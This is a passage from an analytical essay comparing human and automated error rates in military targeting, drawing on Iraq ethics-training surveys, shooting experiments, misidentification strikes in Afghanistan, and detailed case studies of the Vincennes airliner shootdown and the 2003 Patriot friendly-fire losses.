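Admitted property damage fell by nearly two-thirds, far more than chance would explain. The fall in hitting and kicking is weaker evidence that the training worked, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about nine times in 100 if the training had made no difference.

The study had no control group of similar soldiers who answered the same questions at the same times but did not get the training. Something else that changed between August 2007 and the following spring could therefore have caused the improvement. For instance, the soldiers had been in Iraq for longer and may have learned to deal with civilians better. The researchers also compared two different groups of soldiers, and couldn't follow individuals because the questionnaires were anonymous.

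Warner and colleagues address the point about time. Across the whole 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse. The group questioned after the training had also seen more combat than the earlier group. For example, 26% had fired their weapons, compared with 19% before. More time in Iraq and more combat should both have made their conduct worse, so the training is a more likely cause of the improvement. This does not rule out other changes in the brigade, such as new orders or a different pattern of operations.

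Dishonest answers are harder to rule out. The soldiers had just spent an hour hearing from their own leaders that this conduct was wrong and that they should report it. Some may have continued it but become less willing to admit it, even on an anonymous form. Fewer soldiers also reported seeing a comrade mistreat someone, which is some evidence against this because a soldier has less reason to hide another person's offence, but loyalty to the unit could have lowered that number too. On the other hand, the training may have taught soldiers to see more of their own acts as unnecessary, which would have raised the numbers afterwards and hidden part of the improvement.

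The published margins of error run from 10.2% to 17.0% before the training and from 2.9% to 7.1% after it. The true margins are probably wider because of how the soldiers were sampled. The researchers drew 25 soldiers from each of 20 companies, and soldiers in the same company share a commander and often the same incidents, so one badly run company could add several cases at once.

Even with these doubts, the study is a reason not to treat the rate of human misconduct as fixed. A machine that cut property damage to 8% would look much better than the soldiers of August 2007 but worse than soldiers in the same brigade a few months later. An hour or so of discussion also costs much less than a new weapon, so a military ought to try it before concluding that people cannot do better.

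### Anger, combat and opportunity

Arkin's argument depends more on why troops misbehave than on the overall share who do. He cites a near doubling of mistreatment among angry soldiers and those who had seen heavy combat. Harben reports that it also appeared among soldiers who screened positive for a mental health problem.

These groups overlap, since heavy combat makes people angry and ill. Warner and colleagues tried to separate the causes in the survey they gave after the training. Soldiers with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of mistreating non-combatants when no other factors were considered. Once the researchers allowed for combat, depression, time off base, age, rank and a few other factors, the link with PTSD vanished but the link with combat remained. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds by about 7%, so a soldier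 who scored ten points higher than another would have roughly twice the odds. However, only 28 soldiers in the sample had admitted to mistreatment, which is few for a calculation with so many factors.

*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) examines a similar question and supports the same conclusion. Of the factors studied, aggression was most strongly associated with unethical conduct, with a coefficient of 0.30, followed by witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13). The coefficient for PTSD was only 0.04.

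This supports Arkin's point about anger, but opportunity may explain part of the link with combat. Warner and colleagues found that soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base had more than twice as many combat experiences as the rest, and they met more civilians. A soldier who searches 50 houses has more chances to break something than one who searches five. The heavily exposed soldiers could therefore have been twice as likely to mistreat someone during the tour without being more likely to do so at each encounter. The researchers adjusted for time outside the base only by splitting soldiers into two groups at the 20-hour mark, which leaves large differences within each group.

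A military also can't use a coefficient alone to estimate how many civilians a machine would spare. It would need to know how many wrongful shootings came from anger and how many from mistakes that a calm person might have made.

### Shooting under threat and without sleep

Experiments come closer to measuring a real error rate, because the researcher knows who was armed and how many decisions each participant made. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) showed 36 police officers suspects who appeared suddenly on a screen. Some suspects had a gun and fired it, while others were unarmed and surrendered. Each officer did the test twice, once in safety and once facing a small cannon that could fire plastic bullets at them.

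With the cannon switched on, the officers shot more of the suspects who were surrendering. They also fired faster and less accurately at the armed ones. Their eyes moved in much the same way in both conditions, so the researchers concluded that fear had made the officers act more on what they expected to see, rather than changing where they looked.

The officers had become more willing to fire. That raises the number of wrongful shootings, but it may also mean that fewer attackers get in the first shot, and counting only the unarmed people shot would miss that benefit. Software has an equivalent setting, the level of confidence at which it treats an object as a target. Fear does not lower that setting during a fight, which is an advantage over a frightened officer, but a commander who is losing aircraft or soldiers can still order someone to lower it.

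People can learn to cope with some of the pressure. In an earlier experiment, *Training with Anxiety* (2011), Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans had 27 officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes threatened to fire back with soap cartridges. Some officers then practised under that threat and the others without it. Afterwards, the threat no longer made those who had practised under it less accurate, and the benefit was still there four months later. The others shot as badly under pressure as before. This study had a control group, which the brigade in Iraq lacked, but it measured officers' aim, not whether they chose the right person to shoot.

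In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) studied how volunteers chose targets in a shooting simulation where civilians appeared among hostile figures. The people who shot the most civilians were the worst at stopping an action they had already begun, and were not generally the most impulsive. This skill, called response inhibition, can be measured with simple computer tasks, and practice at such tasks reduced the number of civilians the volunteers shot. Nobody was shooting at the volunteers, so the study cannot show whether the training would still help in a real firefight.

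Sleep loss has a subtler effect. In *Sleep Restriction and Cognitive Load Affect Performance on a Simulated Marksmanship Task*, Smith, Cooper and colleagues (2019) allowed active-duty soldiers two hours of sleep a day for three days and had them shoot at enemy targets and signal to friendly ones. The soldiers shot about as accurately as before, but they reacted more slowly, and in the harder version of the task they became worse at telling friend from foe. They did not notice the decline and rated their performance much the same throughout.

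An ordinary shooting test, like the one behind the marksmanship grades that Heller cites, would not have detected this, because it counts hits and every target is meant to be shot. The soldiers' ratings also weaken one of the usual safeguards, which is to have tired people hand over to someone fresh when they feel unfit, because an army cannot expect tired people to know when they are unfit.

None of these experiments provides a human baseline for combat. The researchers chose how many of the figures on the screen would be armed, and that choice affects how often people fire by mistake. Someone who has seen gunmen in half the scenes will expect another, whereas a soldier on patrol may pass thousands of people before meeting one. Plastic bullets are much less frightening than real ones, and a police officer decides about one suspect at close range, not about a vehicle several kilometres away.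 The results are better evidence of how much fear or fatigue worsens performance. A military could use them to decide which conditions its own tests must include, but it would still have to test its own crews on its own targets to measure their error rate.

### Attacks on the wrong people

Collateral damage is harm to civilians from an attack on a real military target, as when a bomb aimed at a gun position also kills a family next door. In a misidentification, the attackers target civilians they have mistaken for fighters. Larry Lewis, who studied US operations for the research organisation CNA (2018), found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

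The distinction matters for any estimate of what a machine could do. Software that could tell civilians from fighters perfectly would have prevented the half of these casualties that came from misidentification, but an attack on a correctly identified gunman could still kill a family behind the wall. More accurate weapons have roughly the opposite limit. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out, after work on several thousand incidents, that a precision-guided bomb does not help civilians when the crew has mistaken them for the target.

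Some misidentifications are fairly simple. In February 2010, US snipers were fighting alongside Afghan troops who had come under fire from a compound. The snipers saw a man in a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon, and when he climbed out still carrying it, they killed him. Afghan police who had been with the snipers all along recognised him as a local farmer only after he was dead.

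The attack in Uruzgan province nine days later involved many more people and took much longer. A US Special Forces team was waiting for daylight to begin a search when it received intelligence that an attack was coming. The crew of a Predator drone saw two large cars driving towards the team and assumed they carried enemy fighters. The crew followed the cars for about three and a half hours, as they changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, were joined by a third vehicle and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the Americans.

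Analysts trained to interpret drone video were watching the same footage at another site. Their descriptions were generally less threatening than the ones the drone crew gave to the team on the ground, and they reported that there were children. But the analysts could communicate with the team only through the drone crew, and the team never learned that they had seen children. Helicopters attacked the vehicles with missiles and then fired rockets at individuals. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually meant women. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

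It is hard to say whose error this was. The analysts saw the children, but the helicopter pilots had to rely on what the crew had told them, and the commander on the ground was protecting a team that expected an attack. Testing the analysts alone might produce a high score even though the chain as a whole failed disastrously. The error rate that matters for delegation is the whole chain's, because a machine would replace some of its links and depend on others. Software that spotted the children would only have repeated what the analysts already knew. Sending their warning straight to the ground team might have prevented the strike, and software could have done that without any authority to fire.

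The drone crew had hours to decide and was in no danger, so the incident also doesn't fit the picture of a frightened soldier with a second to choose. The crew believed from the start that the cars were hostile, and still believed it as the cars drove away. Experiments on threat and reaction time are of little use in explaining such cases, which look more like the scenario fulfilment that Arkin blames for the loss of the Iranian airliner.

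Friendly fire follows a similar pattern, even though a force should know where its own people are. Near Basra in March 2003, two American pilots saw something orange on a line of vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking the vehicles as friendly. They asked their controller, who made a mistaken attack more likely by telling them that no friendly forces were close. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked. They killed one British soldier and wounded four.

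In the main fighting in Iraq that year, 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%, came from American fire, according to CNA. Like the figure for American vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, this is a share of losses, not an error rate. A single incident can also dominate the count. At Nasiriyah, after a false report that there were no friendly troops beyond a bridge, a US aircraft made at least eight attacks on Marines there and killed at least ten. If all of those deaths are among the 19 casualties, that one report accounts for more than half the total. Counting incidents, victims or attacks would give different estimates of how often the pilots erred.

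These errors also became less common when commanders changed how they worked. After an air strike in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians by the American estimate, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force in Afghanistan, put much more weight on protecting the population. Planners placed snipers in advance so that troops would rely less on artillery and bombs. Intelligence units watched an area long enough to learn its daily routines, so that a farmer working at an odd hour would seem less suspicious. Orders issued in 2007 and 2008 had failed to stop the worst incidents, but after these changes the number of civilians harmed by the force gradually fell. CNA found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness or increase in friendly casualties.

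The likely reason is that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. As with the ethics training, there was no control group, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall was due to the new methods. If much of it was, a machine tested against the crews of 2008 would have been compared with methods that the force was about to abandon. The new methods would also have helped a machine, since an autonomous weapon has fewer unfamiliar people to misjudge in an area that people have already studied.

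### The errors that nobody records

CNA's Afghan cases came to light because someone could correct the mistake. Police were standing next to the snipers who shot the farmer. The district police told the Americans within an hour about the attack on the girls cutting grass. In Uruzgan the pilots saw the clothes for themselves. When a bomb falls on a house in enemy-controlled territory, there may be no one to correct the mistake, so the crew goes home believing it hit its intended target and the strike is recorded as a success.

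The air war against Islamic State in Iraq shows how widely official and independent estimates of civilian harm can differ. The US-led coalition reported that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in the country had killed civilians, or about one in 157. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and officials, and compared their findings with the coalition's records. They found that about one strike in five had killed a civilian, a rate 31 times the official one. Some victims lived near a real target, but many others appear to have died because the coalition had outdated intelligence or mistook civilians for fighters.

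The true rate for the whole campaign may have been lower than one in five. The journalists worked in a few areas that Islamic State had held, and strikes on open desert or isolated oil equipment would have killed fewer people. Witnesses can also be wrong about whether a dead man was a fighter, particularly when the fighters wore no uniform. But even if the rate across Iraq was only a quarter of what the journalists found, it was still about eight times the official figure.

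Misconduct on the ground goes unrecorded because the people who know about it are usually the offender's friends. According to Human Rights First, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a friend for killing an innocent person. The share of killings that come to light could be higher than these figures, since one honest witness in a small unit may be enough. It could also be lower, since it is harder to report a friend than to say one would.

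These gaps affect a comparison with machines in a predictable direction. Testers who try out an autonomous weapon on a range know what every target is, so they catch every mistake. If they then set its score against the official record of human strikes, they are comparing all of the machine's errors with the few human ones that somebody noticed. A machine that killed civilians in 2% of its test strikes would look about three times as bad as the coalition's official record and ten times as good as the strikes that Khan and Gopal examined. (Converting such figures to a common scale raises further problems, since a strike may involve one decision or dozens.)

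The bias disappears or reverses once the machine is in the field. If its software mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher and destroys it, the log will record a destroyed missile launcher. To discover the error, someone has to visit the site or at least study images that the weapon did not use. A military that did this only for human strikes would make the machine look better than it was. Any comparison therefore has to select strikes of both kinds at random and investigate them equally thoroughly, including those nobody has complained about.

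## Finding the source of an error: the Vincennes and the Patriot

Investigators who know that an attack hit the wrong target, and have recordings of it, may still disagree about whether a person or a machine made the mistake. A military may want to automate the crew's job if it blames the crew, or give the crew more control if it blames the software.

Two cases are documented in unusual detail. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Arkin treats the Vincennes shootdown as a human failure that a machine might have avoided, while the Patriot shootdowns look like evidence against trusting machines.

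An investigator can test those labels by going through each attack step by step and asking what the machine sensed, what it displayed, what people believed and who could still have stopped it. If the radar was wrong, a better crew might have made the same mistake. If the radar was right but the display made its data hard to use, the designers are partly at fault. If someone misread a clear display, the mistake was theirs, although stress, poor training or a bad order may explain it.

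### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare witnesses' memories with tapes from Aegis, the ship's system of radar, computers and missiles. The tapes recorded, second by second, what the radar detected and which buttons most operators pressed, but not what Captain Will Rogers and his senior air defence officer had selected on their own screens.

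The ship was in the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran-Iraq war. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, by mistake, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian military.

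At 06:43 GMT on 3 July, the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. Local orders required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave Flight 655 that label.

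Civil and military aircraft both use a type of IFF transponder reply called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner, Flight 655, sent the correct reply, Mode III alone with the code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit it, and Aegis recorded this accurately.

However, the ship's identification supervisor was also using an indicator that picked up replies only from a small range of distances, and he had to move this window himself to follow an aircraft. He selected the airliner at take-off but left the window over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew out of it. The indicator then showed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent it, since the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far.

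The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit. Several people thought they had also heard this from the ship's signals intelligence room, but the operator there denied reporting it. The tactical information coordinator, who helped track aircraft, interrogated the plane again and received only a Mode III reply. Even so, another operator labelled it an F-14 on the large screens, and almost everyone kept treating it as one. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the sailor who checked the airline timetable found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the plane was late and the airports were in different time zones.

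At 06:51 one officer saw that the plane was climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but he had many other problems to deal with. The forward gun had just jammed, and to aim the rear gun, the crew had turned the ship so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

In the same minute, the senior air defence officer told headquarters that the ship would shoot when the plane came within 20 nautical miles, unless it turned away. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, agreed but told the ship to warn the plane first. He could have stopped the attack, but he had no usable live data link and had to rely on the crew's description.

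Rogers let the plane pass the 20-mile mark without firing, then heard that it was descending and speeding up. At 06:54:05 he turned the firing key, and 38 seconds later the first missile hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the ship. He had decided within about three minutes and 40 seconds of learning of a possible threat.

### Unanswered warnings

Rogers counted the plane's silence as a sign of hostile intent. The summary of the Department of Defense report lists five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, while Cox counts seven and three. Headquarters had told arriving ships that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. The pilot was probably not listening to the civilian one because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. The warnings also described the plane only by details such as its course, speed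 and height, so a pilot who heard them might not have known they were for him. The crew also could not easily call air traffic control, because each American ship in the area had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour.

Pointing a missile-guidance radar at an aircraft also serves as a warning, because fighters usually have a receiver that detects it. Airliners normally don't. An airliner whose pilot had noticed no warning would therefore stay silent and hold its course, as Flight 655 did. An attacker might do the same, so Rogers could learn very little from this behaviour.

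### A recorded climb and a reported descent

The tapes show the airliner climbing until the missiles hit it. But the tactical information coordinator reported, loudly and repeatedly, that it was descending, and three others on watch also believed this. The reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Until then, crew members had been reading the altitude correctly, giving it in recorded radio warnings as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

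Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the contradiction. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", which Arkin later cited. On this account, the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14, and under stress he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. He had been using every pause on the circuit to remind officers about the plane, because he feared the gun battle would distract them. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and the ship did not record the internal circuit on which he spoke.

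Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake. The distance to the plane was shrinking, and the coordinator may have called out distances that others took for heights, or mixed up the two numbers on his display. Some witnesses who remembered a descent may also have been remembering the plane's fall after the missiles hit. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to the height of the falling wreck 33 seconds later, and several other witnesses remembered the same figure.

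Another explanation involves the track numbers that identified aircraft on the ships' screens. The Vincennes first listed the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, listed it as 4131. When the ships exchanged data, the Aegis computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, data from a British warship attached 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the distant aircraft.

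In her Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the witnesses' recollections with the recorded data. She also concluded that the crew had confused two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had suggested. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up on the data link because it never gave two aircraft the number 4131 at the same time, but someone could still have asked for the airliner by its old number.

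The recorded speeds give some support to Dotterway's view. The ship's report after the attack gave the plane's speed as 445 knots, but the airliner was flying at no more than about 385. The tapes show that in the two minutes or so before Rogers fired, an operator briefly selected 4474, a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots.

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute objects that Rogers had announced his intention to shoot before 4474 reappeared on his ship's screens. That is a good reason to doubt that the number initially led him to see the plane as a threat. But he held his fire at 20 miles, so the number could still have affected his final decision. It doesn't explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent when the correct height was on the display in front of him, so both mistakes may have happened.

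The senior air defence officer could have caught either error by looking at his own display, but he passed the reports on to Rogers unchecked. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

### The frigate that held its fire

The Sides was about 18 miles away and received much of the same data. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the plane was no threat. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, but in the U.S. Naval Institute article Carlson says he was still treating it as an F-14. He thought it harmless because it was slow, climbing and giving off no radar signals, and because American missiles could easily reach it. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship.

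Operators elsewhere in Carlson's control room recognised the plane's code as that of a commercial flight. One of them told Fogarty's investigators that he and a colleague had reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons. That officer did not remember hearing it, and Carlson learned of it only after the shootdown. Carlson therefore made the right decision even though he was wrong about what the plane was.

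The two captains also interpreted the absence of radar signals from the plane differently. Carlson took it as a sign that the plane was not attacking, but Rogers knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off, so it didn't reassure him.

The contrast shows that two trained crews can reach opposite answers from similar data, but one correct decision is little evidence of how often crews are right. The two crews also worked under unequal conditions. The Sides was not in a gun battle, nobody aboard was shouting that the plane was diving, and the plane's course would not take it close to the frigate.

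Carlson might have stopped the attack by questioning it over the radio. He was astonished to hear that Rogers intended to fire, but he assumed that a captain with an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team knew something he did not. His respect for the more advanced machine kept him from voicing his doubt, even though the Aegis data supported it. He later accepted part of the blame.

### The crew, the displays and the captain

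Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He found that the crew had made mistakes but had not been negligent. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, agreed, and the defence secretary ordered the withdrawal of one officer's censure, according to the Department of Defense.

But accurate data don't help much if people under pressure can't find or interpret them. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show height. To see whether the plane was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small console display, remember it and compare it with a later one. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty wanted the window of the IFF indicator to follow the aircraft the operator had selected. The two proposals addressed the crew's main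 false beliefs, that the plane was diving and that it was an F-14. The designers therefore share some responsibility for both, even though the system met its specification.

The software did check some of the crew's actions, and its prompts helped them fire the missiles correctly. In the last two minutes, the ship's air defence coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to authorise the missiles, and each time the system displayed a message to select a weapon. A missile operator waiting for him pressed his own request button more than 20 times. The investigators' timeline contains no similar message to help the crew identify the target by pointing out the plane's climb or its civilian code.

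Rogers had also changed how his crew worked. He gave his best air defence officer the job of advising him on air threats, but that officer also had to report to headquarters by radio. This left an inexperienced officer as the ship's air defence coordinator. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the change had removed a second check on the information reaching Rogers. Fogarty believed the tactical information coordinator had taken the lead because he saw the inexperienced officer as weak. So many people had joined the main internal circuit that messages were hard to get across.

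The U.S. Naval Institute article puts more of the blame on what Rogers did before the airliner took off. He chased the gunboats at high speed into Iranian waters, and they turned towards his ship only after he had received permission to fire. If he had approached more slowly, he might have had more time to identify the plane. On this view, Rogers created part of the stress that Fogarty treated as a cause of the error. The article relies heavily on Carlson, who had become a public critic of Rogers, but Crowe later confirmed to Congress both that the ship had entered Iranian waters and when the boats had turned.

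An autonomous Aegis that followed the same local order might still have shot down the airliner, even if it had misread nothing. One automatic rule in use that morning labelled unidentified aircraft as presumed enemies only if they were flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and Flight 655 was far below both figures. But the local order applied to every aircraft from Iran, whatever its height or speed. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, Rogers would have had to respond in the same way to an unidentified plane that was heading for his ship and ignoring warnings.

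### The Tornado: an aircraft classified as a missile

The machine's main data were right on the Vincennes, but the Patriot's were wrong in Iraq in 2003. The Patriot's software sorts the objects its radar detects into categories, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles and had no assignment to attack aircraft, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The crew therefore had permission to attack the British Tornado, a friendly aircraft, when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

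IFF is supposed to prevent such mistakes. Friendly military aircraft can send an encrypted reply called Mode IV, but the board found that it "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. If no reply arrives, the target could be an enemy aircraft, a friendly one whose reply has failed, or a missile, which has no transponder. The crew can't tell which, so a missing reply gives them no reason to doubt software that has mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

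Radar planes and Aegis ships were also watching the sky and might have exposed the mistake, but the communication links were poor, and so was the ability to recognise when two radars were tracking the same object. A battery could be "very much alone", in the board's words, and even its link to battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

Crews could in principle overrule the software, but the system was largely automatic and the Army had trained them to trust it. The board thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack, when there is little time and most fast-moving objects are hostile. It was a poor match for Iraq, where Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

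### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, they left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later blamed the false report on electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at the battalion's control post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker, which found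 a Navy F/A-18 instead.

The officer's order set off the launch, but he did not know he was deciding to fire. The commanders were using standby status to hold back launches, but they had not changed what the software would do once the launchers were made ready. The arrangement gave them the second look they wanted only if everyone remembered that an order to make the launchers "ready" was now an order to fire.

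The Defense Science Board and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, both say that the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later account, the false track came first and the interceptor found the aircraft by chance. The difference affects the remedy, because better classification software could correct a misclassification, whereas a false track requires a radar that handles interference better.

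An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair. In his view, the board was judging the officer in hindsight, and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

Also during the invasion, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that seemed to be an enemy air defence system. The Defense Science Board treated this incident and the two shootdowns as part of a wider failure to identify friendly forces and share information. More control over their launchers would not necessarily have protected Patriot's operators from a friendly aircraft.

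### What the Army knew before the war

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later versions, and training and battle procedures did not reflect the test results. Crews went on believing that the software would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else to hit at that altitude, and the danger was so great that a mistaken launch seemed an acceptable risk. Patriot, by contrast, works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where its rules were too rigid to handle ambiguous objects reliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

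That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite unconfirmed stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away confident in the automatic mode. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

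Hawley calls the underlying problem "undisciplined automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators, without checking that they can do it. Patriot's developers paid little attention to which tasks remained or how to train people for them. The Army drilled its crews in fixed routines, which did little to prepare them for a strange track on the screen, and tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. A general who ran the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

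For these reasons, Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much. He has some stake in this account, since the Army had ignored his warnings, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the reliance on automatic operation and the training that supported it. The crews' choices still mattered. If the officer who ordered the launchers to ready had kept track of the batteries' mode, the F/A-18 would probably have survived.

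The board's remedy was to give operators more control. Hawley's 2007 report also called for soldiers, not the automated system, to make the final decision to fire. By 2017, however, he had concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then intervening correctly, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect them to. The Army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that it has not lengthened their training much.

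More human control could also let missiles through. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask for permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how many Patriot would have let through under the new rule.

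### Assigning the causes

The table assigns each cause to the part of the system where a change would most directly have removed it. "Command" covers orders, staffing, and decisions about which known faults to fix. Many causes also have a second source.

| Case | Contributing cause | Main source | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The supervisor left the IFF window over the airfield | Operator | Display |
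| Vincennes | Unusual weather probably carried a military IFF reply to the ship | Sensor | None |
| Vincennes | The large screens did not show height | Display | None |
| Vincennes | The crew reported a descent while the plane was climbing | Operator | Software, if the reused track number confused them |
| Vincennes | The senior air defence officer did not check the height | Operator | Command |
| Vincennes | An inexperienced officer was coordinating air defence | Command | Training |
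| Vincennes | Orders presumed that every aircraft from Iran was an enemy | Command | None |
| Vincennes | The captain had taken the ship into a gun battle | Command | None |
| Patriot | Mode IV replies were unreliable | Sensor | Command |
| Patriot | The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile | Software | Command |
| Patriot | Interference created a false ballistic missile track | Sensor | Software |
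| Patriot | Batteries received too little information from other radars | Software | Command |
| Patriot | Making a launcher ready allowed it to fire automatically | Command | Operator |
| Patriot | Crews had learned to trust the software | Training | Command |

Some of these assignments are disputable. A critic of Rogers would give more weight to the gun battle, while Crowe blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into it. The Army board blamed the operator for the failure to stop the attack on the F/A-18.

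"Human error" describes only part of what happened on the Vincennes. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending when their displays showed it climbing, and an experienced officer passed the reports on without checking them. But the displays made these mistakes more likely, and under the orders the plane was already suspect before anyone mentioned an F-14. Calling the whole case "machine error" would be just as misleading, because the radar tracked the airliner accurately throughout.

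"Machine error" accurately describes the Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado and its false missile track. But the Army had evidence that the software made such mistakes and still taught crews to rely on it. Calling the shootdowns "human error" is fair only if the humans include the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures and decided how much training its crews would get.

If a machine had made the crew's decisions, the causes listed under operator and display might have disappeared, but the unreliable IFF replies and the order about aircraft from Iran would have remained. A comparison of error rates should therefore count the Vincennes shootdown toward the rate for crews using Aegis during a battle, and the Patriot shootdowns toward the rate for a largely automatic weapon under poorly prepared supervisors. Counting the Vincennes against people alone, or the Patriot against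 machines alone, would distort both the human and machine rates.

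## Measuring people and AI together in current targeting

Most AI in current targeting is decision support, so the error rate that matters is that of the person and the software together. A military can't calculate it from their separate error rates alone, because it also depends on how the person uses the software's advice. People may catch the software's mistakes or copy them, and they may overrule it when it is right.

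### A crew and its computer

Suppose a crew and a computer each judge recordings of 1,000 harmless aircraft and 1,000 attackers. Working alone, the crew would shoot down 100 of the harmless aircraft and miss 100 of the attackers. The computer alone would shoot down 50 harmless aircraft and miss 50 attackers. The military then pairs them and allows the crew to fire only when the computer recommends it and the crew agrees.

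If the crew judges every aircraft for itself, and its errors are independent of the computer's, it will accept a tenth of the computer's 50 wrong recommendations. The team will then shoot down five harmless aircraft, far fewer than either would alone. But the crew will also reject a tenth of the 950 correct recommendations. Those 95 attackers, added to the 50 the computer missed, bring the team's misses to 145, more than either would have alone.

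A busy crew may check fewer recommendations. If it accepts 80% of them unread and judges the rest, it repeats 40 of the computer's 50 errors and wrongly agrees with one of the other ten. A crew that distrusts the computer and dismisses 40% of its recommendations unread shoots down only three harmless aircraft but misses nearly half the attackers.

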